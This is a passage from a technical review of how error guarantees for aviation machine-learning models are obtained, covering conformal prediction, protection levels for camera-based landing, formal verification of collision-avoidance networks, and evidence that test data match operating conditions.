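That probability is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 errors and a 99% target, about one calibration set in 20 gives a margin that more than 1.6% of new errors exceed. Developers who want 99.99% confidence that their own margin meets the target can apply the binomial limits from held-out testing. They would then have to use the largest of the 999 errors as $q$, typically about 3.4 m for the Gaussian model. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites several works on this stronger property, called training-conditional coverage.

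### How 99% overall can hide 60% in fog

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs. If 2% of pictures show fog, the intervals could contain the true offset in 60% of foggy pictures and 99.8% of the others, and overall coverage would still be 99%. A crew landing in fog needs conditional coverage, which is the probability that the interval contains the true offset for pictures like theirs.

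No method can usefully guarantee coverage at every individual input without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman: if a method guarantees coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution, its intervals must have infinite average length. The theorem applies to inputs that never repeat exactly, which is practically true of camera pictures. The calibration set contains no copy of a new picture, so the data cannot rule out a large error on it.

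Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, coverage within every group that makes up at least a given share of inputs. A crude way to meet it is to lower the overall miss rate. To get 99% coverage in every group that makes up at least 2% of pictures, developers can aim for an overall miss rate of 1% × 2% = 0.02%. Even if every miss fell in one such group, that group would still have at least 99% coverage. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can give substantially shorter intervals on average.

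For the Gaussian model, the drawbacks are tolerable. The margin grows from 2.6 m to 3.7 m, and the calibration set needs at least 4,999 errors. For a model with rare large errors, the margin might become too wide to be useful.

### Partial remedies

Developers can get more useful intervals if they name the groups in advance. When they calibrate separately on foggy and clear pictures, each group gets its own margin and guarantee, but each also needs its own data. Among 999 pictures, about 20 would show fog, far fewer than the 99 needed for a 99% target. The aircraft must also be able to detect which group applies. Barber and colleagues adapt the split method to a restricted collection of groups, such as inputs close to the current one. The trade-off depends on the collection's complexity, which they measure by its VC dimension.

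The width can instead vary with the input. The model predicts the spread of its own error, $\sigma(x)$, and developers divide each calibration error by this spread before sorting. The interval becomes $f(x) \pm q\,\sigma(x)$, so its width is proportional to the predicted spread. The guarantee on average coverage holds even if $\sigma(x)$ is a poor estimate, but coverage in fog improves only if the model predicts larger errors there.

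Predicted spreads vary a lot in quality. In *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues used 12,000 simulated flights to compare three ways of producing nominal 95% intervals for a surrogate model of an aircraft fuel-tank system. Ensembles of networks gave the most reliable intervals but were occasionally overconfident. Networks trained to predict the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles directly gave wider intervals, and switching off parts of a network at random gave intervals with inconsistent coverage. None of the three methods had a conformal guarantee. Adding a conformal calibration step would correct the average coverage but would not make the spreads better at identifying difficult flights.

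Angelopoulos and colleagues developed conformal risk control, which extends the guarantee from whether an interval contains the true value to any bounded loss that cannot increase as the interval widens. For landings, the loss could be the share of estimates during one landing that fall outside their intervals. With 499 calibration landings and a target of 1%, developers widen the margin until the average loss is about 0.8%, which leaves an allowance for the next landing. The expected share on a new landing is then at most 1%. Because this limits only the average, a system could meet the target even if all its estimates fell outside their intervals in one landing out of 100.

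### Changed conditions and time series

If conditions in use differ from those in calibration, the new error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two error distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. A distance of 0.05 could reduce coverage from 99% to 94%. Developers usually cannot calculate this distance, because they would need true values from the conditions of use.

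Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for a change in how often each kind of picture appears. Suppose fog makes up 2% of calibration pictures but 20% of pictures in service. Each error on a foggy picture then counts ten times, and each other error about 0.8 times, when developers locate $q$. They must know or estimate these weights, and the relation between pictures and true offsets must stay the same. The method also reduces precision, since the 999 weighted errors carry about as much information as 380 equally weighted ones. Weighting cannot help if the calibration set contains no foggy pictures.

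Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, does without assumptions about the data and instead corrects itself during use. After each prediction, the system updates its working miss rate $\alpha_t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. The next interval widens after a miss and narrows slightly after a hit. Over $T$ predictions, the observed miss rate must be within about $1/(\gamma T)$ of the target, whatever the data. With γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.2 percentage points after 100,000 predictions but 17 points after the 1,200 predictions of a two-minute operation.

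The method also needs the true value soon after each prediction. A weather forecaster gets it the next day, but an aircraft that could measure its true offset during the landing would have little need for the model. The guarantee covers only the long-run average rate of misses, so they can still cluster in the few minutes when conditions change.

Video frames from the same landing are correlated, so developers can treat each landing as one example, as in a held-out test, and score it by its largest error. A 99% prediction interval then contains the true value in every frame of a new landing with 99% probability, provided that landings are exchangeable. This requires at least 99 calibration landings, rather than 99 frames.

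### Coverage in runway detection, refuelling and spacecraft docking

A vision-based landing system often finds the runway, crops the picture to a predicted box around it, and then looks for the runway's corners in the crop. If the crop cuts off part of the runway, the later steps become unreliable. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction to enlarge the predicted box. They trained two detectors on 11,546 synthetic images and evaluated the enlarged boxes on part of a test set that mixed real and synthetic images.

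The target was for the box to contain the whole runway in 70% of images. Each side could miss in 7.5% of images, a quarter of the permitted 30%, which is cautious because several sides can miss on the same image. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of images, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side. Very few of the original boxes did, so the enlargement is an improvement, but cutting off part of the runway in about a quarter of images is far from acceptable for landing. With the same method, a 99% target would let each side miss in only 0.25% of images and would need at least 399 calibration images.

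Jang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling*, calibrated a three-dimensional estimate of the distance between an aircraft's fuel probe and the basket it must enter. They used 481 samples from seven simulated flights and set a 90% coverage target. On one further flight, the prediction region contained the true position in 716 of 790 samples, or 90.6%. Its half-widths were 8 cm along the approach, 12 cm sideways and 9 cm vertically. The sideways margin takes up almost a third of the 39 cm available to the controller.

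Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are not exchangeable, because samples from the same flight depend on each other. They picked samples at random from each flight to space them out, but this can't remove what samples from the same flight have in common. The evidence for 90% coverage on future flights is therefore closer to seven calibration examples and one test example than to 481 calibration examples and 790 test examples.

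Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) provide the clearest evidence of the effect of changed conditions in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*. They studied a network that locates 11 known points on a satellite. Software uses these points to calculate the satellite's pose (its position and orientation), and a conformal margin around each point leads to a set of possible poses. They calibrated the margins on synthetic images and tested them on 9,531 real photographs of a mock-up under two kinds of laboratory lighting. They then repeated the calibration after using an image-translation network to make the synthetic images look like the real ones.

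| Target coverage | Diffuse light, synthetic calibration | Diffuse light, translated calibration | Direct light, synthetic calibration | Direct light, translated calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 93.7% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 93.6% | 66.0% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 92.8% | 10.6% | 91.3% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 92.1% | 1.5% | 87.9% |

With synthetic calibration, coverage met the 95% target but fell far short of targets just below it, so meeting one target gives little assurance about another. In some failures no pose fitted all 11 margins, and the resulting empty set can serve as an alarm. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) similarly includes conformal prediction among the runtime monitors for vision-based landing, where it discards outputs that are too uncertain. But at the 90% target, an empty-set alarm would have missed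 the 8% of images in diffuse light and 18% in direct light whose set looked normal but excluded the true pose.

Translation reduced these silent failures to about 3%. In the examples shown for the 90% target, the typical margin grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The translation network was also trained on real images taken under the same lighting as the test images, which a mission might not have before launch. Chenni and colleagues present the restored coverage as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

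### Calibrated uncertainty for runway corners

Several landing studies use a model's predicted spread without a conformal step. This spread is calibrated if, for example, the true value falls within the predicted 90% range about 90% of the time.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained networks on about 10,000 runway images to predict the position of each runway corner and a Gaussian spread around it. The average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network, and the typical predicted standard deviation was about 1 pixel. The predictions were slightly overconfident on the validation images, and the paper suggests increasing each standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. Unlike a conformal margin, the corrected spread has no stated probability of containing the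 true corner position on new images.

An Airbus-led team reached a similar result with a different network. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) added uncertainty estimates to an existing runway model without changing its predictions. The uncertainties fitted the errors well in the image but less well after conversion to the aircraft's position in metres. The team attributes the drop to approximations in the conversion, which matter most at long range, and to small errors in the camera's calibration. The training data were internal. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which introduces new public runway data, notes that landing studies typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator.

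Fog was a more serious problem. On a foggy approach to Charlotte airport, the model failed in several frames, and its predicted uncertainties did not consistently reflect this. Navigation software that weights each measurement by its predicted uncertainty would give the camera too much weight. A conformal step calibrated in clear weather would not have fixed this, because it would have multiplied all the predicted uncertainties by the same factor.

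### Protection levels from satellite navigation

Satellite navigation has long dealt with measurements that are usually good but occasionally badly wrong. A receiver uses more satellites than it needs to calculate a position so that it can check whether their signals agree. It also calculates a protection level, a bound on the position error that allows for a fault the check has missed. The probability that the error exceeds this bound without an alarm must stay within a small specified value, the integrity risk. The operation has an alert limit, the largest tolerable error, which corresponds to τ. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system signals that it is unavailable and the crew use other instruments.

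Valentin and colleagues adapted the consistency check to runway corners. Their software finds the aircraft pose that best fits the four predicted corners, calculates where the corners should appear from that pose, and rejects the image if the differences are too large given the predicted uncertainties. When they moved the far end of the runway by 184 m, the check clearly separated the altered cases from the normal ones. The check is weaker if the corner errors are correlated, because it cannot detect an error that shifts all four corners together in a way that matches another possible pose.

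Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, supply the missing bound. For each direction, the protection level is

$$\text{PL} = k\,\sigma + g\,\lambda$$

- σ is the standard deviation of the pose error due to ordinary noise, and $k$ is the number of standard deviations to allow for.
- λ measures how large an inconsistency the check could still plausibly miss.
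- $g$ converts that inconsistency into a pose error, assuming the most harmful fault in any one corner.

In their simulations, the integrity risk is 10⁻⁵. Half of that is allotted to ordinary noise, which makes $k$ about 4.6, and half to faults. They assume that each corner is faulty on one image in 10,000, so some corner is faulty on about 4 images in 10,000. To stay within the half allotted to faults, the check can miss at most one fault in 80.

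With four corners and a noise level of 1 pixel, the protection level along the runway exceeded 700 m at a distance of 2 km. The sideways and vertical levels were 24 to 52 m. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the levels at 2 km fell to less than 140 m along the runway, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m vertically. Increasing the number of points from four to 30 reduced the level along the runway at 1 km from over 400 m to below 26 m.

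The sideways figure of 2.5 m would be well within the runway example's 5 m limit. Conformal prediction would need at least 99,999 exchangeable calibration errors to support a bound at the same probability. Protection levels can be calculated for such small probabilities by assuming that ordinary errors stay Gaussian beyond four standard deviations and that the fault rate is known. Satellite operators have years of monitoring data on faults, but Beyer Bruvik and colleagues point out that no comparable data exist for neural networks, and they leave measuring the fault rate to future work.

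They also assume that corners fail independently. Two of the four would then be faulty together on only about 6 images in 100 million, which is negligible compared with a risk of 10⁻⁵. But a patch of fog or a shadow across the runway threshold could easily displace two corners at once, and with only four corners the check cannot reliably detect a double fault.

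## Exhaustive and formal checks of the learned function

Almost all the guarantees so far leave a small share of inputs on which the error can be arbitrarily large. For the shifted braking-distance surrogate, the proven limit on that share was 4 in 10,000. Some regression models allow a stronger statement, without exceptions:

$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le\tau\quad\text{for every }x\text{ in }\mathcal{X}$$

Here $g$ is a reference function that gives the true value, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of permitted inputs. The statement contains no confidence parameter δ and no distribution $P$, because the limit holds at every input, regardless of how often each input occurs.

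To prove it, developers need a reference function that they can evaluate, or at least bound, anywhere in $\mathcal{X}$. A test set is not enough, because it gives the true value only at the tested points. Each input variable also needs a lower and an upper limit, and there can be only a few variables, because the work can grow exponentially with their number. Surrogate models often meet these conditions, but a model that estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image meets none of them in a useful way.

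### Splitting the input space into regions

*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a method developed by the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace for networks that approximate a function over a well-defined, bounded input space with few dimensions. Developers divide that space into regions. For each region, a solver then tries to prove that the network's error is below a chosen limit at every point.

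The solver uses abstract interpretation: it passes a whole region through the network layer by layer and computes a set that is certain to contain every possible output. This set is usually too large, so a failed proof does not show that the network is wrong. When a proof fails, the developers sample or generate more reference data, divide the region more finely and try again. Clavière's team used the method to verify a neural network that performs an avionics function. The company had already worked with the regulator, EASA, on formal methods for machine learning in *IPC Project ForMuLA*.

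If developers know the reference only at sampled points, they also need a limit on how much it can change between those points. A Lipschitz constant $L$ provides this limit, because the function's values at any two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. For a function of one variable, $L$ limits how steep the slope can be.

### A worked example with one input

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, include a water tank among their test cases. Water flows in at a constant rate and flows out faster when the level $x$ is higher, so the level changes at the rate

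$$g(x)=1.5-\sqrt{x},\qquad 0.1\le x\le 10$$

Suppose a network approximates this reference function and its error must not exceed 0.1. The reference is steepest at $x$ = 0.1, where its slope has a magnitude of about 1.58. If the magnitude of the network's slope never exceeds 2, the error can change by at most about 3.58 per unit of $x$.

The developers divide the range into 355 equal intervals and measure the error at the middle of each. No input is more than 0.014 from a midpoint, so the error at any input is at most 3.58 × 0.014 ≈ 0.05 higher than at the nearest midpoint. If none of the 355 measured errors exceeds 0.05, the error is at most 0.1 everywhere. By comparison, 355 random tests without an exceedance would show with 99% confidence only that the exceedance probability is at most 1.3%.

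The slope bound is simple but conservative, because it assumes that the network may rise as steeply as possible while the reference falls. Mathiesen and colleagues mainly use a better method, which replaces the reference in each region with a straight line and a proven limit on how far the reference departs from it. Between $x$ = 4 and $x$ = 6, the tangent at 5 is never more than 0.0125 from the curve, so it is enough to prove that the network stays within 0.0875 of the tangent. This is relatively easy for a network with the common ReLU activation function, because its output is made up of straight pieces. With only a slope bound, the developers would have to allow for the reference changing by 0.25 between the middle of this region and its edge.

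If the solver finds an input at which the network is too far from the line, the program calculates the true error there. If that error is above the limit, the input is a real counterexample. Otherwise the line was too crude, and the program splits the region in two. Regions end up narrow near the bottom of the tank, where the curve bends sharply, and wide elsewhere.

For a network with three layers of 64 neurons, this procedure proved in about half a second that the error is at most 0.007 over the whole range. A solver that handles the square root directly took 459 seconds.

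### Finding errors that the average hides

Another experiment by Mathiesen and colleagues shows why a proof can be worth the effort even when test results look good. A network predicted 50 future states of a simple system from its two starting values. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, but the procedure found errors above the limit of 0.1. These errors came from two starting points near a corner of the input space, and training data often cover corners poorly.

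The procedure still certified 99.03% of the input space. A designer could let the system rely on the network only in the certified regions and use a fallback elsewhere. But the percentage is a share of volume, so a system that often operates near that corner would need the fallback far more than 1% of the time.

The amount of computation required is the main obstacle to wider use. Dividing each input into 355 intervals, as in the water-tank example, would produce 45 million boxes with three inputs and almost 6 trillion with five. Splitting only where necessary can avoid much of this growth, and Mathiesen and colleagues certified a spacecraft model with seven inputs in 95 seconds. But checking a network with three inputs against a larger reference network, which had 4.2 million parameters, required 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes.

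### Compressing collision-avoidance tables

Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-known application of these methods. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, uses a table that scores each possible action, such as a weak left turn or a strong right turn, in each encounter with another aircraft. It takes the action with the best score. According to *Reluplex* (2017), the table needs over 2 GB of memory, which is too much for many aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the scores, which reduced the size to about 3 MB, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

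Learning the table's scores is a regression task with an exact reference. If every score the network gives is within τ of the table's score, the action it ranks first is at most 2τ worse than the best action, measured by the table's scores.

Early formal work checked selected properties rather than trying to prove such a limit everywhere. For example, the solver in *Reluplex* checked whether the networks advise a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. Such checks can reveal serious mistakes, but they leave most encounters unchecked.

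Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, instead combined the networks with part of the original table. They cut the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines and used verifiers to check, for each box, whether the networks could choose only actions consistent with the table. For boxes without a proof, they stored the table's entries in a "safety net". In flight, a checking module uses the stored entries if the current input lies in one of those boxes and the networks otherwise.

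This gives a guarantee over continuous regions, but Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only one value of the time to loss of vertical separation. That left 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that the stored entries took up less than 0.2 MB, far less than the networks.

### The German Aerospace Center's study

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a 2026 study by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), evaluates the networks at every point in the tables and stores each point at which they choose the wrong action. The tables come from HCAS and VCAS, two simplified, open-source systems for horizontal and vertical manoeuvres. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduced HCAS and VCAS as notional examples inspired by early versions of the real systems.

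The DLR team used all the data for training, validation and testing. The aim was to memorise the table, since there are no unseen grid points, but reusing data this way would normally be a serious mistake. Networks trained to pick the best action needed far fewer stored exceptions than networks trained to reproduce all the scores, so the final networks are classifiers. The same construction would work for a regression model if developers stored every point with an error above τ.

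| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement between networks and table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The DLR team describes these sizes as reductions of almost three orders of magnitude and slightly more than one, but the baseline is the 4 GiB needed for a full ACAS X table, not the much smaller tables that the networks replaced. Storing the best action at each grid point in one byte would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Each of these tables would be smaller than the corresponding combined system and give the same actions, so the study shows that the construction works but not yet that it saves memory. The team expects a more compact format to reduce the VCAS figure to about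 20 MiB, and it presents the study as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for a real product.

### Is the generalisation gap zero?

The paper argues that its exhaustive check satisfies EASA's objective LM-04 because the generalisation gap is "identically zero by construction". This is correct on the grid. The combined system stores the exceptions and so has no errors at any grid point, which makes its average error zero however often each point occurs.

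Real encounters rarely fall on a grid point, so the DLR system moves each input to the nearest point before it consults the networks or the stored exceptions. At long range, the HCAS grid has points at 40,000, 48,000 and 56,000 ft, so the move can change the distance by up to 4,000 ft. Bearings are 9° apart, so the direction can change by up to 4.5°. The original systems interpolate, taking a weighted average of the scores at neighbouring points. Near the boundary between a left turn and a right turn, the two methods can choose opposite actions. The paper calls its method a deliberate deviation from the original and leaves a guarantee for the space between points to future work.

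For a regression model with a smooth reference, a bound on the reference's slope can limit the error between checked inputs. In the water-tank example, moving each input to the nearest of the 355 midpoints adds at most 0.022 to the error. The network's own slope no longer matters, because the system uses the network only at those midpoints. A choice between actions can switch abruptly, so it has no such bound.

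As with the braking-distance surrogate, the guarantee covers only agreement with the reference, which here is the table. If the mathematical model behind the table misrepresents how sharply intruders turn, the compressed system will reproduce the resulting mistakes exactly. Full agreement with the table may also not be ideal. *Reluplex* reports that a network can sometimes outperform the table because its output varies continuously, and storing every disagreement as an exception would remove any such improvement.

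Sensor errors are another limitation. If the measured bearing is 20° off, the system returns the table's action for a different encounter. HCAS also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s, while the standards for the real system cover speeds from 0 to about 1,000 ft/s. Even a perfect table would not establish whether a sequence of actions avoids a collision, because that depends on how both aircraft behave.

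The exhaustive check is still useful because it removes one source of error completely and developers can repeat it quickly. At the speed the DLR team measured on a desktop processor, checking all 36.5 million VCAS points would take about half an hour. A computer a hundred times slower would need about two days, so a manufacturer could run the check on the hardware that will fly.

### What current verifiers can handle

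An annual competition tests neural network verifiers on common problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an event with eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total and an average time limit of about two and a half minutes per problem. The sets vary enormously in scale:

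| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Remaining useful life of equipment | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

The organisers set these problems as challenges, so the tools do not necessarily solve every problem in the table. Despite the large figures for images, a typical image problem covers only a tiny region, though one with many dimensions. It starts from one picture, allows each pixel to change slightly, and requires a proof that the classification stays the same.

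A similar proof for the runway model might show that its estimate moves by at most 0.3 m when each pixel's brightness changes by up to 1%. If the error on the original picture was 0.5 m, it is at most 0.8 m on all those variations. But a picture of the same runway taken an hour later will differ by much more than 1% in many pixels, so the proof does not apply to it. Even proofs around 10,000 test pictures would cover almost none of the pictures the camera will take.

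Some tools offer weaker guarantees for larger networks. NNV, for example, includes a method based on conformal prediction that scales better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

A formal proof also depends on the software that produced it. Vibecheck, the second-placed tool in the 2026 competition, was largely the work of an AI model, Claude, over two months. A manufacturer would need independent evidence that such a tool never accepts a false property. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Some researchers also verify parts of the verifier. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that one tool's splitting procedure always finishes and loses no part of the input space. The proof does not cover the tool's underlying numerical code.

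Rounding causes a subtler problem because many verifiers model exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds at every step, and two computers may round differently. Ladner and colleagues therefore treat counterexamples separately if they violate a limit only within a tolerance of 0.0001, and accept that the status of borderline cases can depend on the software that runs the network. To allow for rounding in a regression model, developers can prove a limit that is stricter than τ by at least the rounding error on the aircraft's computer.

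### Specifying the inputs

Even with numerical sensor data, it can be hard to say which inputs are possible. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* describes the common practice of taking the range of each input in the training data and allowing every combination of values within those ranges, including impossible ones such as sea-level air pressure at cruising altitude. A solver may then find large errors at inputs that no aircraft will encounter, and these errors do not matter for certification.

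Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, which is the smallest region that contains all the data points and the straight line between any two points in the region. This excludes many impossible combinations, and leading verifiers can work with it directly. However, it may also exclude real conditions that are missing from the data, and the proof would not cover those.

Neither approach works for camera pictures. The taxiing network described earlier takes 216,000 numbers as input, and almost every combination of them looks like random noise. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues identify two central obstacles: realistic images are difficult to describe as mathematical constraints, and networks can have millions of neurons. There is also no reference function, because no formula gives the aircraft's true offset from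 an arbitrary picture, and the network would be unnecessary if one existed.

*CAMUS*, by Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, proposes using a simulator to fill both gaps. A simulator turns a few quantities, such as position and lighting, into a picture. The permitted inputs are ranges of those quantities, and the true offset is one of the numbers used to draw the picture. In a similar problem set from the 2026 competition, one network generates road images from a distance to the vehicle ahead and a few random numbers, and a second network processes the images, so only five inputs vary. If the second network estimated distance, developers could compare its output with the distance used to generate the image and try to prove an error limit for every image the generator can produce. The proof would apply to a real camera only to the extent that the generated images match the camera's images.

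## Evidence that test data match the conditions of use

Hoeffding's inequality, the exact binomial limit, PAC-Bayes bounds and ordinary conformal intervals all apply to new examples from the same distribution as the data. If the aircraft encounters a different distribution (distribution shift), these formulas do not account for the change.

### A valid bound and a change in the weather

Suppose the runway model's error exceeds 5 m on 0.1% of pictures in clear air and on 20% in haze. Haze makes up 1% of the test pictures but 10% of the pictures in service. The exceedance rates are then

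$$0.99\times 0.1\% + 0.01\times 20\% \approx 0.3\%\ \text{(test)}$$

$$0.90\times 0.1\% + 0.10\times 20\% \approx 2.1\%\ \text{(service)}$$

A test on 10,000 independent pictures would produce about 30 exceedances. With δ = 0.0001, the exact binomial limit would be about 0.56%, but the rate in service is nearly four times that. The limit is correct for the mixture of weather in the test pictures, which differs from the mixture the aircraft flies in. Collecting more test pictures in the same way would widen this gap slightly, because the limit would fall towards 0.3%.

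In this example only the frequency of haze changes. A change in the relation between pictures and true offsets is a harder case. If a mechanic refits the camera so that it points two degrees to one side, the same picture corresponds to a different offset, and even a previously perfect model will be wrong. A system that acts on the model's predictions or optimises against them can also cause shift.

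### A bound that allows for shift

Importance weighting applies the correction used in weighted conformal prediction to the exceedance rate. Let $w(x)$ be the number of times more common an input $x$ is in service than in testing. Then

$$p_{\text{service}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\left[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}(|e|>\tau)\right] \le W\,p_{\text{test}}$$

where the indicator is 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the largest weight. In the example, hazy pictures have a weight of 10 and clear ones a weight of about 0.91. The weighted average gives the correct 2.1%. Developers who know only that no condition is more than ten times as common in service can still use the inequality, which gives a limit of 3%.

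Developers cannot work out the weights from the test data alone. Weather records might show how often haze occurs at each airport, but the developers also need to know how many landings take place in haze, and whether the haze in their test pictures was as thick. Weights for individual pictures are even harder to calculate, because nobody can estimate the probability density of an image made up of hundreds of thousands of numbers. One workaround is to train a classifier to tell test pictures from service pictures and convert its output into weights. That requires pictures from service, which a new product does not yet have, and the classifier may respond to an irrelevant difference, such as the image noise from a newer camera.

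A condition missing from the test data has an infinite weight, so the bound gives no information about it. Conditions that are rare in the test data leave a large statistical uncertainty. Of the 10,000 test pictures, 100 are hazy, and 20 of those are exceedances. The 99% upper limit on the exceedance rate in haze is therefore about 31%, so haze alone could contribute 3.1 percentage points to the rate in service.

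### Specifying the operating conditions

Developers have to specify the conditions under which the model should work, called the operational design domain, before they can compare any data with them. Two landing projects define their domains numerically. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera system that the Swiss company Daedalean developed and studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The other project is *LARD 2.0*, a public image collection.

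| Condition | Daedalean system | *LARD 2.0* |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway threshold | 560–3,700 m | 280–6,000 m |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | Up to 5° | Up to 3° |
| Descent angle | 2.5–8° | 1.8–5.2° |
| Roll | Up to 30° | Up to 30° far out, 10° in the last 2,500 m |
| Light and weather | Sun more than 5° above the horizon, visibility at least 4 km | Good weather |
| Runways | Hard surface, clear markings, listed in a database | Standard threshold markings, major commercial airports |

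The two projects measure angles from slightly different reference points, but their domains clearly differ. A 7° descent is normal operation for the first system but outside the second system's domain, so test results from one cannot on their own support a claim about the other.

Data are complete if they cover the whole domain, and representative if they also cover it in the same proportions as in service. The two properties favour different ways of choosing test data. The Daedalean data cluster around small sideways angles and descent angles of 3.5° to 4.5°, because pilots usually fly that way. *LARD 2.0* instead samples positions uniformly within its limits, which gives rare positions near the edge as much weight as common ones near the middle, so the average error on its data does not estimate the average error in service.

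Uniform sampling provides enough examples of unusual positions to measure the error there. If developers record the position for every image, they can reweight the results to match real traffic. The *LARD 2.0* generator also accepts recorded flight paths, so they could produce a second set of images with a realistic mix of positions.

### What the MLEAP project found

MLEAP, a two-year project for EASA that ended in 2024, studied this problem. The MLEAP Consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. They concern the operational design domain, the development process and other aspects of data quality. The consortium reviewed more than 80 references, selected the methods that seemed applicable, and tried them on small practice data sets, then larger ones, and finally three aviation tasks. The tasks were transcribing air traffic controllers'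 speech, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong; finding damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%; and replacing the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables.

None of the methods could isolate even a subset of the factors, although ideally a method would measure each one separately. The consortium describes the information from the methods as "fuzzy" and says experts must interpret it. The experiments produced useful results for tables of numbers and for images, but not for speech. The consortium calls the results encouraging overall and dismisses few of the methods, but none of them gives an applicant a single measured figure for representativeness.

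The consortium recommends using the operational design domain to decide in advance what data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to find where the data are still inadequate. If the second step relies on test errors, the test set can no longer provide independent evidence of the model's performance.

The consortium lists common mistakes that make a model look better than it is or limit its performance. They include unsuitable training objectives, unsuitable evaluation metrics and a poor split between training and test data. The Daedalean study shows how much difference the split can make.

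### Daedalean's landing study

The Daedalean system solves a regression problem. One network finds the runway in a 12-megapixel picture. A group of four networks then uses a small crop around the runway to estimate six numbers, such as the angle between the runway's sides and the distance in pixels to its threshold. Conventional software converts these numbers into the aircraft's position, using the runway's true width from a database.

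The developers had more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports and more than 30,000 synthetic ones. To check coverage, they divided each of three position variables into ten intervals, giving 1,000 boxes, of which about 700 contained data. Many of the empty boxes represent dangerous situations that pilots avoid, such as a steep approach far to one side. The data also included too little bad weather, no desert surroundings and no runways wider than 50 m. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the data were not complete enough.

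The 70% figure depends on how finely the developers divide the space. With one interval per variable, coverage would be 100%. If they also divided the aircraft's three orientation angles into ten intervals each, there would be a million boxes, and 200,000 images could fill at most a fifth of them. A box counts as covered whether it contains one image or 5,000.

The comparison of errors is more informative. Balduzzi and colleagues kept several groups of images out of training and reported errors measured partway through a training run. The table shows the error in the estimated distance to the threshold, in pixels. The last column gives the share of errors within one predicted standard deviation, which should be about 68% for well-calibrated Gaussian errors.

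| Images kept out of training | Median error | 95th percentile | Within one predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| Random frames from the training flights | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| New approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches, Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| New approaches, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

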